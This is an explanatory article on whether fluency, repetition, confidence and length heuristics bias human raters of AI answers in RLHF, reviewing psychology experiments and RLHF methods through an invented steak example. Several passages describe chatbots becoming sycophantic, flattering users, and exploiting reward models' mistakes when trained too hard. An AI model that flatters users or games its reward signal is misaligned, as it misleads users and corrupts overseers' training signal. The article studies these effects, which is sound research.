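# Fluency, confidence and agreement heuristics in human judgment, and whether they bias human raters of AI answers

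## What do human raters do, and why would it matter if they shared the same shortcuts?

A rater is a person who scores an AI model's answers, or picks the better of two, usually for pay. AI companies train their chatbots partly on these judgments, so chatbots tend to produce what raters tend to like. Psychologists have long reported that people judge whether a statement is true, or whether a speaker knows the subject, by signs other than the content, such as how easily the words read, how sure the speaker sounds, whether the speaker agrees with them, and how much text there is. If raters do this with AI answers, and most of them lean the same way, training will push chatbots towards answers that are easy to read, confident, agreeable and long, even where they are wrong.

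### One rating task

In an invented example, a user writes that searing a steak seals in the juices, and asks how hot the pan should be. The belief is common but mistaken. Searing browns the surface and adds flavour, but juice still gets out. The model produces two answers. Answer A congratulates the user on knowing the secret of a good steak, explains over four smooth paragraphs how heat closes the surface and locks in moisture, and recommends a very hot pan. Answer B, in two sentences, also recommends a very hot pan and says that searing probably doesn't hold the juices in, though it does improve the taste. "Probably" is a hedge, a word or phrase that signals uncertainty. B is the better answer because it includes everything useful in A and corrects A's error.

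The rater sees the two answers side by side and chooses between them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a common five-step scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. In its early work, the AI company Anthropic used eight steps, which rules out ties, and then reduced each rating to A or B before training on it. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine answers at once (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

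The rater is often not the person who asked the question. In the steak example, answer A directly flatters a rater who wrote the question, but if a stranger wrote it, A agrees with the rater only if the rater happens to hold the same belief about juices. Lambert passes on a question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers. Separating the two jobs might keep sycophancy, a model's excessive agreement with its user, out of the data. This is hardly practical in a long conversation, because someone has to keep it going.

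### What happens to the choice

Suppose the rater picks A. The choice goes into the preference data, the collection of such judgments that a company uses to train or test a model. For InstructGPT, this data covered about 33,000 prompts. The company then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The reward model takes a question and an answer and produces a single score. Only the difference between two answers' scores matters. In the version that Ouyang and colleagues used, a one-point difference means about a 73% chance that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and equal scores mean a 50% chance for each.

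The whole method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), after its last step. In that step, the chatbot writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues also penalised the chatbot for drifting far from its behaviour before this step, because training too hard for a high score leads a chatbot to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

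Each entry in the preference data records two answers and which one the rater preferred, but usually not why. The label is the same whether the rater believed the part about the juices, liked the tone, or skimmed and took four paragraphs as a sign of care. If long, confirming answers win often enough across thousands of pairs, length and confirmation will also raise the scores of answers to questions no rater saw.

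RLHF is now one stage of training among several. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically and train on the result. AI models also replace human raters in much of the remaining work, since a human judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Still, Lambert reports that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and offers the rule of thumb that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" while AI-made data are the reverse. If raters shared a shortcut, that would cast doubt on "low-bias". Lambert is comparing human data with AI-made data, though, and elsewhere in the same book warns that preference data can carry sycophancy and a taste for wordiness into the finished model.

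### Why a sensible person might pick A

A rater has to know something about meat, or look it up, to judge the steak answers on their merits. It is much easier to notice which answer sounds as if an expert wrote it. Judging by that impression is a heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people use something easy to see, such as tone, to judge something hard to see, such as truth.

*Heuristics, History of* (Hertwig and Pachur, 2015) traces both sides of an old dispute in psychology over whether such shortcuts are a fault. From the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people facing a hard judgment of probability often substitute an easier one, such as how readily examples come to mind. They did so by setting problems on which this substitution leads to the wrong answer. Such problems are well suited to proving that a shortcut exists, but they are a poor way to find out how often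 it fails in ordinary life.

From the 1990s, Gerd Gigerenzer and others argued that a shortcut is neither good nor bad in itself. Hertwig and Pachur describe a test on 19 sets of real-world data, with tasks such as guessing which of two cities has the higher rate of homelessness. One simple rule was to check the clues in order, starting with the most reliable, and decide by the first that separated the cities, ignoring the rest. When the methods had only three to ten examples to learn from, this rule predicted new cases better than linear regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. How well a shortcut works therefore has to be tested, as Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) insist in *Heuristic decision making*.

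Whether a shortcut helps or harms a rater's judgment depends on cue validity, which is how well a cue predicts the thing it stands in for in a given setting. Suppose we collect 100 pairs of answers that differ in both quality and length, and count how often the longer answer is better. If the count is 70, length is a useful cue. At 50 it is worthless, and at 30 the longer answer is usually worse. The count will differ between questions about tax law and questions about steak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a model of judgment that the psychologist Egon Brunswik built on this idea, which assesses people by comparing how much a cue reveals in a particular environment with how they actually use it.

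A preference for long answers is not in itself a bias, since it is reasonable where longer answers are more complete. It is an error where they are merely longer, as with the steak. To show that raters are making this error, a researcher has to vary only the cue while keeping the quality of the answers fixed, or know which answers are right and check the raters' choices against them. The steak pair alone can't show which cue influenced a rater, because A is longer, smoother, more confident and more agreeable than B.

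Validity can also fall during training. Suppose longer answers are usually better at first because they contain more information. A reward model learns to favor long answers, and the chatbot learns to give them to every question. Length then no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones, and raters who keep relying on it will be wrong more often.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

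Suppose a hundred raters judge the steak pair and sixty choose A. Some of the sixty made a random error, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button, and would choose B if they saw the pair again tomorrow. Others chose A because they like full explanations, while some of those who chose B find long answers tiresome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that some tasks may have no single correct preference, so these differences in individual taste need not be mistakes. But most of the hundred, whatever their tastes, may also feel some pull towards the answer that sounds surer. If that pull leads them away from the better answer, it is a shared bias, an error in the same direction for most raters.

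Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who wrote a book on the subject with Kahneman, illustrate this in the Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* with two teams of five shooters who all miss the bullseye. The first team's shots cluster below and to the left of it, while the second team's shots scatter widely around a point close to it. Averaging the shots cancels much of the second team's error but leaves the first team's average just as far off. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman also distinguishes variation in one person's judgments from steady differences between people, which is roughly the difference between random error and taste.

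Adding more raters reduces random error. The average rating still reflects the tastes of the people the company happened to recruit, so a different group could give a different result. A bias that raters share remains however many there are, and a new group would have it too.

Some evidence suggests that separate groups of raters prefer similar answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors whom they had screened with a test, and a second group who had not taken it. Two raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons in the screened group and 77% in the other. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group they had not seen 69.6% of the time, slightly less often than the 72.4% for the raters whose choices they had trained on. However, raters would produce the same figures whether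 they all recognised good answers or were all misled by the same shortcut. The evidence is also limited because the groups came through the same suppliers and worked on material that was over 96% English.

Random error and bias may also be hard to separate. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings express no real preference, because people without an opinion make one up from whatever the situation suggests. In two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions instead of scattering randomly. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. These judgments about harm don't measure the effect of length or confidence, but raters with no view on a question are probably the most easily swayed by an answer's tone.

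### How large is an effect?

Psychologists usually report the strength of a cue as an effect size, written *d* or *g*. It is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from their average. Suppose raters score answers from 1 to 7, and a clumsy answer averages 4.0 while a smoother version of it averages 4.3. If the standard deviation is 1.5, *d* is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2. The other measure, *g*, is *d* with a correction for small studies, which tend to overstate effects. With twenty people in each group, *g* is about 2% lower than *d*.

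By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Suppose we draw one score at random for each version, and the scores follow a bell curve. The smooth version would have the higher score about 56 times in 100 at 0.2, 64 at 0.5 and 71 at 0.8, compared with 50 if there were no effect. Effect sizes from different studies are hard to compare directly because they depend on the spread of the scores as well as the gap. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the same 0.3 points would have given a *d* of 0.5. A small effect still matters if it points the same way in many thousands of choices.

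### From psychology to AI training

Researchers at Google DeepMind think it likely that raters have biases of this sort. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, list several that could distort ratings:

- primacy and recency effects, or extra weight on what comes first or last
- egocentric bias, the habit of taking one's own view as the normal one
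- self-enhancement bias, too rosy a view of oneself
- acquiescence bias, a tendency to say yes
- risk-aversion
- myopia, the neglect of later consequences

They suggest that egocentric bias might lead raters to endorse answers that match their own beliefs, and that reward models might then score sycophantic answers higher. They leave open why raters prefer longer answers. Raters may value the extra information, or they may like length itself, especially when they are tired or can't assess the content.

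The shortcuts on this list are only suspected. Shah and colleagues take them from general research on human judgment, say that the list is incomplete, and include neither confidence nor ease of reading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* does list a "confidence bias" among common faults in preference data, but its example is a fluent wrong answer that raters prefer. This treats fluency and confidence as one cue, although an answer can be easy to read and still hedge.

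For any of these cues, the worry about AI training rests on a chain of claims:

1. The shortcut exists. People rate the same content more highly when the cue is there. A well-known laboratory result may shrink or vanish when others repeat the experiment.
2. It acts on ratings of AI answers. Judging a line of trivia in a laboratory is a different job from comparing two full answers with a page of instructions at hand.
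3. It holds across cultures. A tone that sounds competent in one country may sound boastful in another.
4. It holds across expertise. A food scientist would probably spot the error in A, however well it read.
5. Normal rating conditions do not remove it. Clear instructions, or time to look things up, might be enough to turn most raters to B.

Working conditions could also make raters rely more on shortcuts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) stresses that raters are paid workers in managed production systems, often on contract, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) says that people rely more on shortcuts under time pressure.

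Each step in the argument could be wrong even if the others are right, and the consequences differ. If a shortcut is local to one culture, a company that recruits all its raters there still gets the full bias, while one that recruits more widely may dilute it. If experts are immune, companies can avoid the bias on specialist questions by paying for expert raters. If better instructions remove the effect, the remedy is cheap. And if the shortcut doesn't carry over from the laboratory to AI answers, the psychology could be sound but wouldn't explain why chatbots flatter their users.

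## Why does text that is easy to process seem truer?

In the steak example, answer A reads more smoothly than answer B. Processing fluency is the felt ease of perceiving, reading or understanding something. Psychologists have reported many experiments in which people take this ease as a sign of truth. Experimenters have varied the colour of the letters, the choice of words or how often people encountered a statement, and only some of their results have held up.

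Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, describe three sources of ease. A statement can be easy to perceive because the print is clear, easy to recall, or easy to grasp because the reader was already thinking about related ideas. In longer prose, style also affects ease. Markowitz (2024), in *From complexity to clarity*, looks at common words, short words and sentences, and writing that is closer to a story than to a formal report.

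### How ease could turn into belief

The usual explanation is that readers feel how easy a sentence is to process but don't notice what made it easy, so they take the feeling as a reaction to the content. When they are judging whether the sentence is true, the ease makes it seem truer. It could equally lead them to other judgments, such as that the author is clever.

If this is right, ease of reading should stop influencing judgments once its cause is obvious. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, tested this on Stanford students, who read an essay from a graduate school application and rated the writer's intelligence from 1 to 7. In one experiment, 51 students read the essay in either Times New Roman or an awkward italic font. The average rating was 4.50 for the plain font and 4.04 for the italic one. In another, 27 students read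 either a normal printout or a faint, streaky one from a printer low on toner. The average rating was higher for the faint copy, at 5.0 compared with 4.0 for the normal one. Oppenheimer argues that everyone recognises low toner, so the students discounted the difficulty and overcorrected.

Both experiments were small, and the contrast between them is less clear than it looks, because the cause of the difficulty wasn't really hidden in Oppenheimer's experiment either. He had printed the instructions in the awkward font too, so that students would attribute the font to the experimenter, and the five he interviewed afterwards had done so.

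*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* summarises a common explanation, that people learn from experience to associate ease of processing with truth. Mikell and Powell explain why this would be sensible. A sentence that feels familiar is probably one the reader has heard before, and since people mostly try to tell the truth, having heard it is some evidence that it is true. True statements may also come up more often in the same form. For example, people who know the capital of Australia all say Canberra, while people who are guessing split between Sydney, Melbourne and other cities.

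On this view, fluency is a somewhat valid cue to truth. But it may be of little use when raters don't already know whether a statement is true, which is when they most need a cue. In experiments, people found true statements easier to read than false ones only when they already knew which were which.

If people have learned to associate ease with truth, training should be able to reverse the association. In 2007 the psychologist Christian Unkelbach taught participants to associate easy-to-read colours with false statements and hard-to-read colours with true ones. Afterwards they also judged repeated statements less true than new ones, the reverse of the usual effect, which suggests they had learned a new meaning for ease in general. But a later paper, *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, reported that the association was harder to reverse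 when the training used repetition instead of colour, and that what people learned about colour did not carry over to repetition. It should have carried over if every kind of ease produced the same feeling with the same learned meaning, so repetition seems to affect judgments of truth in some way that clear print doesn't.

### Two founding experiments

In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino became the first to show experimentally that repetition makes statements seem truer, according to *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*. In three sessions, two weeks apart, students rated how sure they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true. Few students would have known whether the statements were true, and some of the statements appeared in every session. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings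 of the others did not change.

Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. In most later experiments, participants first read a set of statements, often while doing something unrelated, such as rating how interesting each one is. Minutes or weeks later, they judge the truth of a mixture of old and new statements.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested whether statements that are easier to read seem truer even without repetition. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Blue and red letters were easy to read on the white screen, while green, yellow and light blue ones were harder. The students called the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones slightly more often (*d* of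 about 0.13). With a difference that small, the easier statement would seem truer than the harder one about 54 times in 100.

### A rival explanation

Unkelbach and Sarah Rom later proposed a different explanation for why repeated statements seem truer, called the referential theory. In Calio, Musch and Nadarevic's summary, it assumes that people judge a statement by how many matching references they have in memory and how well these fit together. Someone who reads "Osorno is in Chile" recalls whatever they know about Osorno and about Chile, and reading the sentence links the two. When they read it again, the references fit together, and the sentence seems true. It is also easier to process the second time, but on this theory the fit is at least part of why it seems true.

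Both accounts predict that repeated statements will seem truer, but contradictions can test them against each other because a contradiction can be easy to process and still fit poorly with memory. After reading that Osorno is in Chile, a person should find "Osorno is in Peru" fairly easy to process because the name is now familiar, but the sentence conflicts with the remembered link to Chile. Ease alone can't explain the results of one such experiment by Unkelbach and Rom, which Mikell and Powell describe. People responded faster to contradictions of statements they had seen than to new statements, yet rated the contradictions as less true.

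These participants had not been warned that the statements might be false, so they may reasonably have believed what they read. Mikell and Powell therefore ran three experiments, with 1,020 people in all, in which the task made it clear that some statements were false. They also used more distant implications, as in the pair "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986" and "The space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003". The two statements share few ideas, and a reader has to work out that they conflict. Seeing the first statement of such a pair still shifted people's ratings of the second.

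Both explanations can be partly right. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) used response times to separate the stages of a judgment in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*. In an experiment with 75 people, repetition sped up the basic processing of a statement, biased people towards answering "true" and made evidence for that answer build up faster. All three effects were weaker after a week than after ten minutes.

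If text seems truer because it is easy to process, then polish should make any AI answer more believable. If the reason is instead that the text fits with memory, an answer becomes more believable by repeating what the reader has already heard, and polish may add little.

### How strong is the effect of repetition?

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Nearly all the studies came from Europe and North America. The estimated average effect was *g* = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. At that size, a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 60 times in 100.

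This figure already includes a correction for signs of publication bias. The results of small studies vary more by chance, but without publication bias they should scatter evenly around the average. Here, most small studies found large positive effects and few found weak or negative ones, which suggests that many disappointing results were never published. Ye and colleagues modelled how the effect grew as studies became less precise, and used this to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find.

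Missing data are another weakness. Ye and colleagues had to fill in the standard deviation for 136 of the 366 effects, and the average ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the method they used. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, had abandoned their planned meta-analysis because so many papers left out basic figures that they thought no valid average was possible for the literature as a whole.

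The exact average is therefore open to doubt, but the evidence that the effect exists is much stronger. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested it in a registered report, which a journal commits to publishing before anyone knows the results. They analysed data from 567 people, who rated the truth of statements immediately, a day, a week and a month after first seeing them. Repetition raised the ratings, though less as the gap grew. Registered reports are a harder test than most, since in psychology they support their hypotheses only 44% of the time, against 96% for ordinary papers (Henderson, 2021, *Dispelling illusions of truth*).

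How much an average of 0.37 says about any particular situation is another matter. Ye and colleagues' estimates imply that the true effect varies between settings with a standard deviation of about 0.45, which is more than the average itself. If these effects follow a bell curve, roughly one experimental set-up in five would show no effect or a reversed one. To find out why, the researchers compared studies on more than a dozen features. These are the averages for some of them:

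| Feature of the experiment | Average effect (*g*) | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Claims, such as opinions | 0.47 | 12 |
| First reading with no task | 0.47 | 73 |
| First reading with an unrelated task | 0.42 | 213 |
| First reading with a judgment of truth | 0.10 | 78 |
| No sign of whether the statement is true | 0.43 | 287 |
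| A sign that it is true | 0.70 | 33 |
| A sign that it is false | −0.18 | 40 |
| Same wording the second time | 0.36 | 350 |
| Same meaning in new words | 0.63 | 16 |

When people had to judge a statement's truth the first time they encountered it, repetition had little effect on how true it seemed later. Ye and colleagues suggest that judging truth brings relevant knowledge to mind, so people rely less on how easy the statement is to process. This protection seems to fade after about two days, which may be why Hasher and her colleagues still found an effect of repetition even though their students judged truth in every session.

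Signs of falsehood, such as feedback, unreliable sources and phrases like "it is unlikely that", mattered even more. On average, they made repeated statements seem less true than new ones. Simple labels, such as a note that fact-checkers dispute the claim, had almost no effect, though this finding rests on only five results. The effect was weaker for headlines, perhaps simply because many of these studies used real or fake news that people could partly judge, while trivia experiments deliberately use statements that nobody knows.

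The size of the effect did not reliably depend on whether people read or heard the statements, whether they took part online or in a laboratory, how long they had to answer, or whether the statement was true. General warnings that some statements were false didn't clearly reduce it either. The higher figure for reworded statements in the table is based on only 16 results and was not reliably different from the figure for identical wording. The effect was larger when people's first view of a statement lasted more than five seconds, but this result weakened under other assumptions about the missing data. All the features together explained about 37% of the variation between studies.

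Repetition affects some people more than others. *An overview of TED* analyses a database of individual answers from 56 studies. Its model implies that in experiments where the only choices were true and false, a typical participant calls about 50% of new statements true and about 65% of repeated ones. The size of this shift varied more between people than between experiments or statements. If the differences between people follow a bell curve, about four in five are more likely to call a statement true when it is repeated, and the rest are unaffected or less likely to. A large group of raters would therefore share a bias towards repeated statements, even though some individuals wouldn't have it. The average effect in the database, 0.70, is larger than the one Ye and colleagues found, but the database covers only studies with open data and the figure isn't corrected for publication bias.

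### Ease without repetition

Repeating a statement makes it easier to read, but also more familiar and better connected in memory. Changing only how the statement is printed is a cleaner test of ease, but the evidence that easier print makes a statement seem truer is much weaker.

In a 2008 experiment, statements seemed truer when clear print came as a surprise after a run of faint print. Aktepe and Heck (2025) followed this up in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, with two online studies that varied the colour contrast and the length of the runs. High contrast did make reading easier, since participants read those statements faster, but neither contrast nor surprise affected ratings of truth. When Aktepe and Heck combined their data with earlier studies, the effect of contrast looked less robust than psychologists had thought. *Multinomial models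 of the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) also calls the results for kinds of fluency other than repetition mixed, but describes the effect of repetition as very robust.

An effect of wording has held up no better. In 2010 Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke reported that people believe concrete sentences more than abstract ones with the same content. "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson" seemed truer than "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens", although both are false. The proposed explanation was that an action verb such as "wrote" calls up a vivid picture that seems easy to verify. Two AI answers often differ in small stylistic ways like this, although being concrete isn't quite the same as being easy to read.

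The original experiment had 46 participants and found an effect of 0.48, measured in standard deviations of the difference between each person's two average ratings. Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons repeated it as a registered report, with help from Hansen, in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (2019). They used translations of the original 52 statements and added some with local references in place of Swiss and other distant ones. The effect was 0.08 among 246 students in British and American classrooms, and 0.11 among 220 people online. Both confidence intervals include zero and allow an effect of up to about 0.2, but not one as large as the original. In her thesis, Henderson concludes that there is reason to be sceptical of other truth effects that rest on subtle changes.

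Visual ease may matter more for judgments other than truth. Vogel, Silva and colleagues varied repetition and visual contrast independently in two experiments. Repetition had the stronger effect on whether people thought a statement was true, and visual contrast had the stronger effect on how attractive they found it. A rater asked which answer is better overall, and not just which is more accurate, could still respond to how the answers look.

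### Plain words and fluent lecturers

Raters read whole answers rather than single lines about cities, and Oppenheimer's other three experiments come closer to this. In the first, he took extracts from six application essays and made two altered versions of each. One replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a thesaurus, and the other replaced every third one. Seventy-one students each read one version, decided whether to admit the applicant and said how sure they were. Their answers gave a score from −7 for a confident rejection to 7 for a confident admission. The originals averaged 0.67, the partly altered versions −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1.

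Swapping words by rule can also produce bad English, which might by itself explain the low scores. Oppenheimer's next experiment therefore compared two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Students rated the author as more intelligent when they read the simpler translation, whether or not they knew Descartes wrote it. In the third experiment, Oppenheimer replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. The author's intelligence rating rose from 4.26 to 4.80 (*d* = 0.44), although it should have fallen if mechanical swapping were the problem.

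The statistics behind these results are weak. Psychologists usually want a difference so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. Oppenheimer counts all three experiments and the one with the awkward font as meeting this standard. But with the usual two-sided tests, his published figures give probabilities of about 9%, 6%, 5% and 10%. The experiments all point the same way, which is some evidence for the effect, but none is convincing alone. Oppenheimer also warns that Stanford students may be unusually able to see through difficult vocabulary, and that the results apply only to needlessly long words.

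Markowitz asked GPT-4 to turn the abstracts of 800 papers from the journal *PNAS* into short summaries that a scientist from another field could understand. These were simpler than the summaries the papers' own authors had written for the same purpose (*d* = 0.58). In an experiment with 274 Americans, readers of the AI summaries thought the scientists more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent. Oppenheimer found the opposite effect on intelligence, so plain words don't reliably make an author seem intelligent.

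Markowitz also designed the experiment to bring out the effect of style, choosing the five pairs of summaries that differed most in their use of common words and telling participants to "make your judgments based on how the summary is written". The result may not apply to raters whose instructions stress accuracy. In a further experiment, people understood the research better after reading the AI summaries, so a preference for them at least partly reflects their usefulness.

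Research on popular science has found a similar pattern, which psychologists call the easiness effect. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 people animated summaries of studies in either plain or scientific language. Viewers of the plain versions found the studies more credible and felt more confident that they could evaluate them. Several earlier experiments with written texts had similar results, and in some, readers of easy texts also felt less need to consult an expert. For a rater, this confidence could matter as much as any direct effect on belief, because someone who feels able to judge an answer unaided is less likely to look anything up, and so less likely to find the mistake about the meat juices.

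The easiness effect has exceptions. Salzmann and colleagues cite one study in which it appeared only when the text agreed with what readers already believed. They also describe experiments in which references, details of methods and other marks of science made a text harder to read but more credible. An AI answer full of citations and technical terms might therefore seem more credible even though it is harder to read.

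Students think they learn more from a lecturer who stands upright and makes eye contact, even when they learn no more, according to *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*. In the original experiment, by Shana Carpenter and colleagues, an instructor delivered the same script either smoothly and without notes, or slumped and haltingly. Students learned about as much from both versions but expected to remember more from the smooth one. In follow-up experiments with a 22-minute lecture, students again rated the fluent instructor higher, but on the whole they weren't more confident about what they had learned. A lecturer who stands straight and doesn't hesitate also looks confident, so these experiments can't show whether students were responding to ease or to the impression that the lecturer knew the subject.

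### Which kinds of ease does an AI answer have?

A rater normally sees both answers in the same typeface on the same screen, so they rarely differ in contrast. Their layout can differ, for example when only one uses headings, but experiments on coloured letters provide little evidence about the effect of layout. Smoothness of delivery applies only to AI models that speak.

People associate smooth wording with AI more readily than they do other kinds of processing ease, and Markowitz's comparison supports the association. There is moderate evidence that smooth wording makes text more credible, but the evidence conflicts on whether it makes an author seem intelligent. It may also have little effect on which of two answers from the same model raters prefer, since both are probably well written. It should matter more when raters compare answers from a polished model and a clumsy one, or from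 an AI and a human.

The effect of repetition is the best supported. A rater seldom reads the same answer twice, but may well see the same claim twice. In the steak example, answer A repeats the user's claim in other words, and many raters will also have heard it for years. Answer B contradicts the claim, and people tend to rate a statement as less true when it contradicts something they have just read. Repetition could therefore favour A even if both answers were equally well written. However, the effect may be small for raters who stop to ask whether the user's claim is true, since it averaged only 0.10 in experiments where participants did the same.

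## Does a longer answer persuade because it is longer?

If people simply preferred whatever was easiest to process, they would tend to choose short answers. Answer B about the steak is two sentences long and takes a few seconds to read, while answer A is four paragraphs and takes much longer. A long answer can still read smoothly, so processing fluency doesn't count against answer A. But when both answers read smoothly, fluency gives no reason to prefer the longer one, so if raters like length, something else must explain it.

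Readers may have learned that people with a strong case usually have more to say, and so take length as a sign of strength. They may also take it as a sign of effort. Or they may want what a longer answer often adds, such as an extra reason or a worked example. Extra words that add no information should make an answer more persuasive if readers go by length or apparent effort, but not if they want content.

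### Three arguments or nine

The best-known experiment on this question, published by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo in 1984 as *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, varied the number of arguments. Undergraduates read an editorial in favour of a comprehensive exam that students would have to pass before graduating. It gave either three or nine arguments, which were either strong or weak. *top 10 reasons*, a later study of how many reasons to give, quotes one of each kind. The strong argument was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating. The weak one was that requiring the exam only of graduate students was "analogous to racial discrimination". Petty and Cacioppo told some students that the exam would begin the next year, and others that it would begin in ten years.

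The marketing researcher Rhia Catapano summarises the results in *15 reasons you should read this article!*. Students with little at stake agreed more after nine arguments than after three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students with a lot at stake agreed more after nine strong arguments than after three strong ones, but less after nine weak arguments than after three weak ones.

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) built a general theory around results like these. People want to hold correct opinions, but they differ in how much thought they are willing or able to give a message. The less they think about the arguments, the more they rely on simple cues, which in this theory include the number of arguments. This implies that a rater who is bored or knows nothing about meat will be more impressed by the length of answer A.

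However, this result doesn't show that people like extra words, because nine arguments also give more reasons than three. A student who doesn't want to check them might reasonably guess that a policy with nine points in its favour is better than one with three. "Strong" also has an unusual meaning in this research. As *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) discusses, researchers pick strong arguments by testing which prompt favourable thoughts, not by checking whether they are sound. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* adds that the standard materials mix up how well an argument supports its conclusion with how attractive a result it promises. A careful reader who prefers the strong version may just like the idea of a top rating.

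According to Radboud University's *The quality and quantity of arguments*, researchers have rarely repeated the 1984 experiment, even though well-known advice on persuasion is based on it. A project that began at Radboud in June 2026 will repeat it twice exactly and twice approximately, then combine all the replications, but it runs until 2029.

The older evidence is mixed. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, a 1987 experiment, also compared nine arguments with three. It found no effect of number, either overall or among the less involved students. Its abstract suggests that the students may all have read carefully because the experimenters had mentioned their final exam. Shelly Chaiken (1980) found that the number of arguments affected involved readers, while uninvolved readers went by how likeable the speaker was, which is nearly the opposite of what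 Petty and Cacioppo found. Perhaps careless readers use whichever cue is most noticeable, so length sways them only when no other cue stands out more.

Psychologists have tested a related prediction of the theory much more thoroughly, that people who enjoy thinking should be more sensitive to the quality of arguments. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* records a replication with 2,365 participants in which strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but the difference in sensitivity between people who enjoy thinking and those who don't was not reliable. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* did find that difference among 1,219 people in nine places, though it was much smaller than in the original study. The theory is probably right that thoughtful readers attend more to content, but this seems to explain only a little of how people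 respond.

### When more looks suspicious

Extra arguments can also make a speaker seem biased. In one of three experiments by Catapano, Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala, 369 people saw an Instagram post that gave either three or nine arguments for a brand of iced coffee. Those who saw nine thought the post's author was more expert, but also more biased, than those who saw three. They rated the coffee slightly higher but were no more interested in trying it.

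In another experiment, 374 people read either one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant, all written by the same person. Ten reviews again made the reviewer seem both more expert and more biased, and didn't improve people's opinion of the restaurant. In a third experiment, with 969 people, even a second review made the reviewer seem more expert and more biased. Most participants expected a reviewer to post only one review.

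Catapano concludes that seeming more expert and seeming more biased cancelled each other out. This is plausible but uncertain, because the researchers measured these impressions and did not vary them independently. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025), a journal article on the same idea, describes the drawback as the impression that the speaker is trying to persuade.

If this explanation is right, raters might take a chatbot's long answer as a sign of expertise without becoming suspicious of it. People know why someone might oversell a restaurant, but a chatbot has no obvious stake in whether searing keeps the juices in. Raters also probably expect several paragraphs from a chatbot but one review from a customer.

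### The same information in more words

Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came closer to testing length itself. They wrote each argument in two versions, one of about 160 words and one of about half that. The long versions were wordier and had more detail, but gave essentially the same information. Students in a pilot test found the two versions about equally strong and easy to understand.

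In the main experiment, 120 psychology students first listed what they knew about preserving the environment and what they had done about it. A week or two later, each read an interview in which a biology student gave three arguments against preservation, either all long or all short. They then gave their own opinion on a 15-point scale.

Among the 39 students who had listed the least, those who read the long version were about 1.5 points closer to the speaker's view than those who read the short one. Among the 40 who had listed the most, the gap was about 0.1. This pattern is consistent with people relying on length when they can't judge the content. But the experiment was small, with only 8 to 14 students in each combination of knowledge, length and quality, and the difference in length's effect between the groups was not statistically significant. The data are also compatible with a modest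 effect on everyone.

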